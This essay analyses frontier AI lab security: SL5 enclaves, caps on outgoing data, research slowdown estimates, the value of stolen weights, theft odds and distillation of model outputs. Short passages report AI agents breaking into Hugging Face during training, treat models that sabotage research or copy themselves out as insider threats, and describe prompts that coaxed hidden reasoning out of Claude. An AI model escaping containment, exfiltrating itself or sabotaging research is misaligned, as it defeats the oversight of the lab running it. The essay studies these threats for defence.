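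The enclaves also limit how a lab can use its chips. Each enclave must be in a single facility, enclaves may not be directly networked to each other, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. This might make it infeasible to train a model across several datacentres. The drafters speculate about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which couriers carry the day's updates between sites. Suitable chips may also not be ready in time. The drafters want chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer, but the hardware protections of Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor.

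Strict security seems especially harmful to mechanistic interpretability, which largely consists of changing something in a model, looking at the result and trying again. That is hard to do if every piece of code must be tested and signed first. Other safety work, such as trying to make the strongest model misbehave, depends on giving many people wide access to that model. Strict security would therefore probably slow safety research more than capabilities research, and this loss isn't counted when a lab's lead is measured in months of capability.

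The draft covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, and a complete standard would add many ordinary controls. On the other hand, a lab that guards only its weights and encryption keys has fewer physical requirements to meet than one that also tries to prevent sabotage and the theft of ideas.

### Protecting ideas as well

The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for protecting ideas have to cover whiteboards, chat messages and lunch conversations as well as files. Each level includes the ones below it.

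| Level | Examples of added measures | Expected effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No personal devices or removable drives for research, formal compartments with codewords, software that monitors staff behaviour | Noticeable limits on flexibility, though defence contractors already work this way |
| 4 | Air-gapped production networks, two-person access to the most sensitive ideas, reviews of publications and foreign travel, remote work only from approved places | Much more friction, and possibly fundamental changes to offices, datacentres and development tools |
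| 5 | Sensitive work only at approved secure sites, government-style clearance, no staff shared between top compartments | Severe limits, with no exceptions even when systems are down |

The last column has only qualitative descriptions because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no percentages. The experts disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth the cost, and also about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money, while most from the intelligence services considered them essential for defending against states.

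Of the panel's twenty participants, four had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence, one in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was well placed to judge how an attacker would get in, but its views on lost research time are largely those of people who would impose the security rules. The researchers who would have to work under those rules might estimate a larger loss, though they would have their own reasons to exaggerate it.

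A lab can protect its weights and its ideas at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. The burden at level 2 is minimal, consisting of encrypted devices, role-based access, and sharing sensitive results only with the teams that need them. This combination avoids most of the measures in the table and leaves the weights much better protected, but many ideas will leak.

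### Limits on outgoing data

The strong measure that slows research least is probably the one Brundage relies on, a cap on the data that can leave the datacentre. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, while almost all uses of it produce comparatively tiny outputs. He imagines a lab that lets a list of permitted queries and responses through up to a certain daily volume and carefully reviews anything else. The lab could decide for each model how much convenience to give up for security.

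Capping outgoing traffic makes large weight files slow to steal. At 1.3 megabytes a second, roughly the rate of two high-definition video streams, a 10-terabyte file takes 90 days to copy out. If that is the cap on all outgoing traffic, a thief would have to use the entire line unnoticed for the whole period, and everyone else's work would stop. A thief who hid in a tenth of the traffic would need 900 days, by which time the model would be obsolete. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional leading lab protects a model of this size by closing many of its fast connections, and the scenario assumes that this slows progress fairly little.

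A cap of this size would leave plenty of room for research. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so 1.3 megabytes a second carries more than 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,000 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. The same cap would be far too low for a service with hundreds of millions of users, whose model has to run in datacentres with heavy outgoing traffic. Caps therefore best suit unreleased models, which make up a lab's internal lead. Once a lab sells access to a model, it needs another way to protect the copies that serve customers.

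Thiergart and colleagues make the bandwidth cap the last line of defence. Because hardware enforces it, it limits the loss even if an attack goes undetected. They have not settled how low the cap should be, and they warn the method works only if the protected model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. To save bandwidth, a lab can strip the model's reasoning from its answers, send summaries instead of raw results, or have the protected model write a high-level plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out.

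The file may be much smaller than 10 terabytes. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in 25 days at 1.3 megabytes a second. At half a byte each, a common degree of compression, it would take less than 13 days. Compression makes a model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that. To get back to 90 days, the lab would have to lower the cap to about 0.36 megabytes a second for the one-byte version or 0.18 for the half-byte version, which would shrink the room for legitimate traffic in proportion.

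Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder. If most of a model's advantage comes from this later training rather than from the large base model, a rival with a comparable base model might need only the later improvement. It could perhaps fit that into a file much smaller than the full weights, or train its own model on a large stolen sample of the outputs. The outputs would then also be worth stealing, and a cap would protect less if it let more of them through.

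How serious this is depends on how models develop. K3 gained a good deal from size, and DeepSeek R1 from a comparatively cheap later stage of training. I think caps remain worth having even for smaller models, because a theft that fills a monitored line for two or three weeks is still conspicuous. But they shouldn't be a lab's only defence. They also don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, which is why Brundage's version includes guards and requires several people to know about and watch any work near the chips. Nor do caps cover the encrypted drives that move data between enclaves.

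A cap barely slows most researchers. It affects those who need large files, such as copies of a half-trained model or recordings of a model's internal activity, and those who move data between sites. A fair guess is that a lab would need a one-off effort to reorganise these transfers, and that the continuing slowdown would be a few per cent at most.

### From lost productivity to lost progress

If researchers get 30% less done, the lab's progress falls by less than 30%, because progress also depends on computing power, and the chips keep running while people wait. Under a common simplification from economics, monthly progress is proportional to L^a × K^(1−a), where L is the amount of research labour, K is the amount of computing power, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much progress depends on labour.

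If *a* is 0.5 and security cuts researchers' productivity by 30%, progress falls to 0.7^0.5 = 0.84 of its former rate, a slowdown of 16%. If *a* is 0.3, the slowdown is 10%. Nobody outside the labs knows the right value, and people inside them may not know it either.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that AI companies would be roughly indifferent between twice the computing power and researchers who work 1.6 times as fast. If so, 1.6^a equals 2^(1−a), which makes *a* about 0.6. He also considers 1.35 times plausible, which gives about 0.7. These values rest on impressions rather than measurements. They put more weight on labour than the even split does, so the same 30% loss would slow progress by 19 to 22%.

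| Productivity lost | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.6 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 19% | 22% |
| 50% | 19% | 29% | 34% | 38% |

Greenblatt's comparison is about the speed of each researcher, and he adds that employees do not work in parallel nearly as well as chips do. Approvals, slow imports and air gaps make everybody slower, so the higher values of *a* apply to them. A rule that shuts some researchers out of a project only reduces the number of people working on it. A lab that has to exclude a third of its staff therefore loses less than a third of its useful labour, particularly if it can choose whom to keep.

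The formula is too optimistic in two respects. First, it assumes that computing power can replace missing labour equally well however little labour is left. When researchers produce half as much, they may not be able to design enough worthwhile experiments to keep the chips busy, so the bottom row probably understates the slowdown. Second, it assumes that strict security doesn't reduce computing power, although the SL5 draft might prevent a lab from using several datacentres for one training run. If strict security also made a tenth of the chips unusable, the 16% slowdown would become 21%.

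A 16% slowdown comes to about two months a year. That is roughly equal to GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over its nearest American competitors on the Epoch index in April 2026, but less than a third of its lead over Kimi K2.6.

### The estimates people have given

The two most commonly cited slowdown figures, neither of which comes from observation, imply very different productivity losses in this model. With *a* at 0.5, Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown means researchers lose 19% of their productivity, which is plausible for an air-gapped lab. Brundage's hypothetical 50% slowdown would mean a 75% loss. He thinks that adopting every measure at once would be quite disruptive, and that this is why companies are tightening security gradually.

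The closest thing to an insider's estimate is *The Checklist* (2024), a personal essay by Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic. Bowman wrote that weight security at the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL-3), a scale of risks and the precautions they require, does not depart much from good industry practice. He called security at the fourth level (ASL-4), which must withstand all but the most sophisticated state attacks, "a rough upper limit" on what Anthropic expected to manage without heavily interfering with research and deployment.

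That corresponds roughly to SL4, so the slowdown would become severe somewhere between SL4 and SL5. But "heavily" could mean anything from 15% to 50%. Bowman also stressed that the essay did not commit Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He was writing in September 2024, before AI agents did much of the labs' work. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch also expects SL5 to be very costly, but he gives no figure either.

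In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses were meant to contain the labs' own models, so they are weak evidence of how research would go under strict security, but they give a sense of scale for the one-time delay of switching to it. If a lab stopped all research for two weeks, it would lose about as much time as it would in five months at a 10% slowdown. The August pauses covered only part of the work, so the labs must have lost less. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer had seen no great analysis of how much is lost per unit of time when frontier training halts.

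Without better evidence, I would guess that caps on outgoing data combined with restricted access to the weights slow research by 1 to 5%, an air-gapped network along the lines of the SL5 draft by 10 to 20%, and such a network plus the fifth-level compartments and living restrictions for protecting ideas by 20 to 40%. The first range assumes that most researchers can work through an interface. The second and third correspond to researchers losing roughly 20 to 35% and 35 to 65% of their productivity, if labour and computing power contribute equally to research. The switch itself might set research back by one to three months, which would fit a six-month transition at roughly 80% to 50% of the normal pace.

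These numbers may fall with practice. Brundage says nobody knows how quickly weight security gets easier with experience, and that companies and governments could share the cost of developing it. He would start with confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted while they work on it, and with published designs for interfaces that let staff use and fine-tune a model without reaching its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware that would protect the weights and greatly reduce the number of places an attacker can strike. If such hardware worked, a lab could relax some of its rules for staff.

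It may also become possible to measure the slowdown directly. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock SL5 datacentres with frontier labs. Researchers could give the same research task to two comparable teams, one inside a mock datacentre and one outside, and compare how many experiments each runs per week. Even a rough result would be better evidence than any existing figure.

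### AI agents inside the isolated network

The SL5 Standard is designed mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research. In such a lab, agents do much of the work that strict security makes slow for people. They don't need the usual background check or a daily trip to a windowless room. A strong model running inside the network replaces the outside code assistant and can answer many of the questions researchers would have looked up online. Agents can also review code before a human signs it, and rewrite outside software that the lab no longer trusts. Stein-Perlman expects AI to greatly speed up some security work before labs need SL5, and suggests that labs focus for now on the parts AI won't help with much. This speedup would mostly reduce the delay from switching to strict security.

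Agents also increase the proportion by which each remaining human step slows research. In the earlier example, a day's wait for approval reduced the number of experiments a researcher could run by 17% when each took five days. If agents do the same work in one day, the same wait reduces it by 50%. A lab whose agents wait for people loses some of the speed they provide, and a rival with looser rules pulls ahead by more than it would have when people did all the work.

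Outgoing data would also rise. Ten times as many agents (60,000) would produce about 12 megabytes of text a second, enough to carry out a 10-terabyte file in less than ten days. The lab could keep more of the agents' work inside the enclaves, but code there has to be tested and signed. Or it could have weaker models carry out the plans in the outer network, but it would lose some of the benefit of the better model.

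The agents are themselves a security risk. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as an insider threat, but leave specific measures against it to later versions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated too. After such an incident, a lab has good reason to make people check more of what its agents do, which is where checks slow research most.

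On balance, agents probably reduce the slowdown from strict security if they can run their own experiments in the outer network without a person approving each one, as the draft allows. If a lab's managers do not trust agents to do this, my guess of 20 to 40% for the strictest regime may be too low.

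## Estimating what stolen weights give a rival

Strict security slows a lab down but makes theft less likely. How much of its lead the lab would lose to a theft depends on what the rival can do with the stolen weights, how soon it can use them, and how long the advantage lasts.

### The contents of a theft

A thief with enough chips can run the model for its own staff and customers. Anyone who holds the weights can also train them further and remove the model's refusals. In AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, a fictional model withstands nearly every attempt to trick it while it runs on its owner's servers. After an outside evaluator fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs detailed instructions.

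Some uses of stolen weights need few chips. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption. Officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. A state might want a model with abilities that threaten encryption even if it had almost no AI industry. Measuring a lab's lead in months does not capture the harm from such a theft.

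The thief can also use the model to write training data for its own models. A paying customer sees finished answers, but providers often hide the reasoning behind them. Someone who holds the weights sees all of the reasoning and the probability the model gave to every possible next token, so each example teaches the thief's model more than a copied answer would. The thief also has no provider limiting the number of requests.

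The file also shows part of the model's design, namely how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. It doesn't show which data the lab used and in what order, or which experiments failed before one worked. The thief gets a research assistant too, which can write code, run experiments and analyse the results.

A stolen copy comes without the training code, the data or the people who built the model, and without the next model, which the leader may already be training. In AI 2027 the leader updates its best model every day, so a stolen copy begins to fall behind immediately. The thief also has to supply the chips. A Chinese company with a fraction of its American rivals' computing power could give a stolen model to its researchers long before it could serve hundreds of millions of users.

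### The jump and the delay before it

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of a rival, counting its unreleased models. When the rival puts a stolen model to work, its lag shrinks from *L* to *d*, the sum of the model's age when the theft begins, the time to extract it and the time to put it to use. The theft therefore moves the rival forward by *L* − *d* months.

If a lab leads by nine months, a rival might steal a copy of its model that is one month old. Extracting the weights takes a few days, and getting the model to run well on the rival's chips takes two months of engineering. The delay is then about three months, so the jump is about six. These numbers are invented, but some can be checked against what labs do. The copy may be older than a month if the thief has to wait for a chance, and the engineering takes longer if the leader built the model for chips that the rival doesn't have.

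Each month that security adds to the extraction shortens the rival's jump by a month. In this example, a cap on outgoing data that stretches the copying to three months cuts the jump from six months to three, even if the thief gets the whole file. If the delay reaches nine months, the rival will have built an equivalent model by itself and gains nothing from the theft. A lab can therefore protect its lead by slowing theft as well as by preventing it.

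### How the gain decays

After the theft, the rival has a model it could not yet have built itself, but the leader keeps improving its own. How quickly the rival falls behind again depends on how fast it can improve the stolen model.

In the worst case for the rival, it runs the model and learns nothing from it. Six months later, in the example, its own programme reaches the same level, and from then on it stands exactly where it would have stood without the theft. In the best case it improves the stolen model as fast as the leader improves the original, and it stays three months behind for good. Between these extremes, let *v* be the rival's pace as a share of the leader's. The rival's lag after T months is *d* + (1 − *v*)T until it is back at L. The retained gain, *r*, is the share of the jump that the rival still has at that point:

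r = 1 − (1 − *v*)T / (L − *d*), but never less than zero.

| Rival's pace after the theft | Retained after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no improvement on the copy) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% of the leader's | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The table uses the six-month jump. A smaller jump vanishes sooner at the same pace.

A typical follower keeps up partly by copying what the leader has already shown to work. A rival that steals an unreleased model is ahead of everything the leader has published, so it has nothing newer to copy until the next release, and it is still as short of chips as before. Its pace should therefore drop below the leader's. The size of the drop is unknown, but half to three quarters of the leader's pace seems a fair guess for a Chinese developer, which would leave it with between nothing and half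 of the jump after a year. An American rival with as many chips as the leader would keep more of the jump, but it would also face lawsuits and criminal charges if anyone found out.

The formula leaves out one lasting benefit. The rival can use data from the stolen model in its next training run, so it keeps some of the gain even after the copy is obsolete.

Each new theft shortens the rival's lag again. With a pace of 50% and a theft every six months, its lag in the example would move between three and six months and never return to nine. But a theft that the leader notices makes the next one harder. In AI 2027, the Chinese leadership expects to succeed perhaps only once, so it must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one while security may improve. A rival in that position would tend to wait for the most valuable model it thinks it can still steal.

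### Speed as well as position

A stolen model moves the rival forward, but it doesn't speed up the rival's later progress unless the model can do a good part of AI research.

AI 2027 expresses this with a research multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress that a lab makes in one week with AI help. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from growing computing power, so a multiplier of M speeds up overall progress by a factor of roughly (M + 1)/2. In early 2026 the leader's model, Agent-1, has a multiplier of 1.5, and its theft would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. Overall progress would speed up by up to a quarter, or about three extra months of ordinary progress in a year. The true gain is smaller because the rival has models of its own. Dean puts the rival's multiplier at 1.15 at the end of 2025, which reduces the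 gain to about two months a year.

The next model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic research, while the rival's own models multiply it by 1.5 at the end of 2026. With the stolen model, the rival's overall progress runs at 2 times the ordinary rate instead of 1.25, so it gains three quarters of a month of ordinary progress in every month of use. After eight months the gain reaches six months, as much as the jump in the earlier example, and from then on the faster progress is worth more than the initial jump.

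This gain accumulates with use, so the benefit of the theft no longer fades on its own. But the leader has the same model, and usually a better one, so a thief can at most cancel the leader's advantage in tools. The thief still has fewer chips for experiments. In the scenario's June 2027, the leader spends 6% of its computing power on running 250,000 AI researchers and 25% on their experiments. The leader holds about a fifth of the world's AI computing power and China about a tenth, so China would need about 60% of its computing power to match both, but only about 12% to match the AI researchers alone. A thief could thus run as many AI researchers with a modest share of its computing power, but it would struggle to run as many experiments.

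Research models may be getting close to the point where this matters. Anthropic warned in its amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (thezvi, *AI #193*). Companies list risks broadly in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that the acceleration has happened. But it suggests that a theft in 2027 could be worth more to a rival than the same theft in 2025, even if the lead in months were the same.

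### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the most detailed public account of what a theft might do to a lead. It describes one imagined future, and Kokotajlo and his co-writers think events could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster. In the scenario, the leading American lab, OpenBrain, protects its weights at SL3. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its main developer, DeepCent, trails by about six months. The Chinese government then begins to merge the country's AI research into one project.

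In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The attackers use an insider's administrator rights to get into about 25 servers and extract the encryption keys through a side channel, a weakness that leaks secrets through a chip's behavior. They then copy about 4% of the 3-terabyte model from each server, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic, and finish in less than two hours. Dean expects a file of 8 to 10 terabytes at that time, but without a cap on outgoing data the extra size would add only a few minutes. With a cap of 1.3 megabytes a second, even the smaller file would have taken 27 days to copy.

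By August, DeepCent is two months behind. The leader's multiplier reaches 4 in March and 10 in June, which shows how the gain develops.

| Date | Leader's multiplier | Rival's multiplier | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 times |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 times |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 times |

The multipliers come from Dean, and the last column divides one by the other. DeepCent's lag falls from six months to about one in April and is two in August, so it keeps most of its gain for at least half a year. But its research speed relative to OpenBrain's is lower in August than before the theft. By then it advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips. Part of the later widening comes from American sabotage, which Dean expects to slow the Chinese project by 40% in December.

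The fall from six months to two is too large to attribute to the stolen weights alone. In the same months, China pools its researchers and chips, and a spy inside OpenBrain passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The scenario has no branch in which China does all this but the weight theft fails, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the weights.

Critics also doubt that there would be only one theft. After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections, and China never gets the later models. The critics argue that smaller models, compression and reinforcement learning all make limits on connection speed less effective, and that China would probably have carried out a second theft, taking at least the results of the later training and perhaps the full weights. That would have kept the rival's lag short. Even so, China would have had time for only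 a few thefts, because OpenBrain builds only about three main models before it reaches SL5 at the end of 2027, and each operation would take a month or more.

Some of the scenario's starting conditions have matched events. Chinese models were six to eight months behind on most measures in 2026, close to the six months in the scenario. Security has developed about as Dean expected, or a little more slowly. He forecast that the leading lab would protect its weights at SL3 by December 2026. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the Financial Times reported that month that security assessments put both labs at or below SL3. Daily Sabah adds that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it.

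The chip gap looks wider than in the scenario, where American companies have seven times China's computing power in August 2027. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at about 16. If that is right, a real thief would fall behind faster than DeepCent does. In July 2025, the scenario's forecasters also added a year and a half to their median timeline for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, although they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

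### The public record

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Since then, attackers have repeatedly got into systems where labs keep their ideas, but none is known to have reached a frontier model's weights.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, covers most of the known cases. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI, which says the hacker reached only chat channels open to the whole company. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of AI documents on behalf of China. In July three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached OpenAI's main code repository, which OpenAI says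 contains no weights. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Later that month a startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic's chat channels, where employees discuss sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data accessed as business contacts and basic account records.

Three people with a commercial AI model and far fewer resources than a state reached internal systems at a leading lab. This suggests that the first step of a theft is fairly easy and that protecting the weights depends on the later steps. The list also overrepresents intruders who announced themselves or whom prosecutors caught, and a competent intelligence service would try hard to avoid either outcome.

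In April, Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking nine companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they would notify the government of threats. On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to get at their weights. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the companies did not immediately respond, and no answer seems to have become public since. Khanna warned that China could wipe out America's lead with a single click. A theft could wipe out most of the lead for a while, but the lasting loss would depend on the retained gain.

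The lack of publicly known thefts is less reassuring if the public would rarely hear of one. Dean reports that ten security specialists at a January 2025 workshop put the chance that the US government would learn of a state's theft within a month at 47% on average. The government might then keep it secret. Suppose that, before considering the lack of reports, we put the chance that some state had stolen frontier weights by now at 30%. If the public would have heard of one theft in four, hearing of none should lower that estimate only to about 24%. If the public would have heard of half of them, it should fall to about 18%.

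### The chance of a theft

The most quoted number comes from a poll that Dean used for his forecast. In November 2024, 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley were asked whether they agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Twenty-one (78%) agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed. Respondents did not estimate the probability of theft, so the 78% is only the share who agreed. People who attend such a workshop are also more likely than others to take the threat seriously.

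A rough conversion to an annual chance is still possible. If the group as a whole meant a 70% chance by the end of 2029, spread evenly over five years, the annual chance is about 21%. If the group meant 50%, the annual chance is about 13%. Both figures are for a theft from any American company. Three equally attractive targets would each face a chance of 5 to 8% a year, but the lab with the best model would face more than an equal share. A reasonable range for the leader at today's security is 5 to 20% a year, though there is very little evidence behind it.

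Strict security can lower this figure only to the extent that it works against a determined state. For weights, Dean defines each security level as a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal them in under two months. The estimates below use a 20% chance that a state makes one top-priority attempt in a year. The success rates for current security and SL4 are guesses, and the SL5 rate follows from Dean's definition.

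| Security | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| About today's level | 80% | 16% |
| SL4 | 50% | 10% |
| SL5 | 5% | 1% |

The last row favors the defender, because top-priority operations can run for years. If the state kept trying all year, with an independent 5% chance of success every two months, it would succeed in 26% of the years in which it tried. The chance of a theft in any given year, including years with no attempt, would be about 5%.

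It is also doubtful that a lab aiming for SL5 would reach it. In the 2024 poll, 63% agreed that no AI company would achieve SL5 protection for its weights without government help and a law requiring or strongly encouraging it. The ten specialists gave a 42% chance that a datacentre cluster as large as OpenAI's Stargate project would meet the standard before 2028. They gave even odds that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if it selected researchers to avoid this. According to the table, a lab that accepts the burden of SL5 but achieves only SL4 would cut its yearly risk by 6 percentage points instead of 15.

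Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker. If they are right, theft is already unlikely at a lab that meets SL3, and stricter measures would prevent little more. Other RAND experts were more pessimistic, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, likewise treats security against superpowers as implausible. On that view, theft remains likely whatever the lab does, so strict security again prevents little. Strict security preserves the most lead time if states can beat today's defences but could not beat much stronger ones.

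Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, agrees with the first half of that view. She told the Financial Times that the companies are not yet fully at SL3 and are well short of what they would need against China, as Gupta reports. Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. There is much less evidence for the second half, that a lab could build adequate defences, because no lab has built them yet.

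## Allowing for distillation from model outputs

Even if a lab secures its weights perfectly, it still earns money by letting customers query its models. A rival can pose as a customer, collect the answers and train its own model on them. Weight security cannot protect whatever part of the lead is lost this way.

### How answers become training data

Labs routinely distil their own models, because a small "student" taught by a large "teacher" is cheaper to run, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate. The American labs object when rivals use disguised accounts to distil these models against the terms of service.

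A thief who holds the weights can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which is distillation in the original technical sense. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the service doesn't reveal these probabilities to customers, so they train the student to predict the teacher's finished text instead.

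*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how that text is useful at several stages of training. In pre-training, the teacher can write extra material and weed out errors and duplicates. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates the teacher's best solutions. In reinforcement learning, the teacher can mark the student's attempts. A capable marker is needed to judge whether a program still works after translation into another programming language, though not to check a sum.

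The most valuable text for distillation is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, since it shows how to reach a solution. Providers usually hide it for that reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Distillers look for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it down step by step. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that in August Chinese firms found an exploit that exposed the models' actual reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved to close.

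In an example from the same article, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model, and a small model has a lot of room to improve, so a company trying to build a frontier model from a competitor's answers should expect a smaller gain.

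### What the outputs leave out

Distillation works best for a skill that a model can demonstrate in text and that the rival has not yet learned to train. Lambert thinks a little data from the best model in such an area can bring a large improvement. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* uses the example of a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A rival could collect suitable problems, obtain a frontier model's solutions and train on them to get started.

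A rival that distills a model learns only from the questions it asks. LawAI's legal commentary says the model remains a black box to the rival, which therefore has to rebuild the ability in a model of its own. That takes chips and a good base model, whereas stolen weights already include the base. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller models but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

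Lambert says that researchers have often seen training on a teacher model's outputs make the student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. The strongest model on the market may therefore be a poor source of training data, but its weights would still be useful to a thief who only wanted to run it.

Greenblatt has suggested that the gains from reinforcement learning may be the easier part to extract. Suppose one training attempt in 1,000 at a problem succeeds. The leader needs about 1,000 attempts to find one good solution, but a rival who can query the finished model may get it with a single question. addxorrol (2026) similarly argues that a second mover can skip much of a more or less random search. The Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in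 early 2024. If Greenblatt is right, a larger share of that computing power now produces gains that are easy to copy.

Lambert draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. He expects distillation to matter less as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, which has to use the student's own attempts. Generating those attempts is most of the cost, and a rival cannot buy them from anyone.

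They may both be partly right, because imitation reduces the compute the student needs for its own practice. If copied solutions raise its success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten (invented rates), it needs about ten attempts for each success. It still has to run those attempts, and on long tasks even ten take a lot of compute. At ten million tokens per attempt, one success would take 100 million tokens. So the leader's advantage probably lasts longer on long tasks, where practice takes the most compute, than on short problems with a clear answer.

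### What the labs and agencies disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the activity through internet addresses, payment details and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Lambert estimated that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which implies a total of roughly 160 billion to 400 billion tokens. As a rough comparison, Epoch AI, cited by CNAS, estimated that the supervised fine-tuning data for DeepSeek R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens.

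| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |

CNAS argues that even a third of the total would exceed R1's data by orders of magnitude. On these figures, an equal third would be about 8 to 21 times R1's data, and the three labs' shares were far from equal. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, collected less data than its own earlier dataset contained, and Lambert expected the effect on its next model to be negligible. Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough to improve a model's later training considerably. But Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, and token counts don't measure how much the student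 models learned.

When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Chinese developers therefore need almost no time to start copying a released model. Most of the delay before they release their own model must come from gathering enough data, training on it and preparing the release.

OpenAI made similar accusations that month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026), an America First Policy Institute brief, quotes OpenAI describing operations that combined synthetic data, data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. These statements support the claim that Chinese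 firms use American models' outputs at several stages of training, but they don't show how much longer those firms would have taken without the outputs.

In April the White House joined in. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the models only appear to match, measuring the lag with public benchmarks overstates how effective distillation is.

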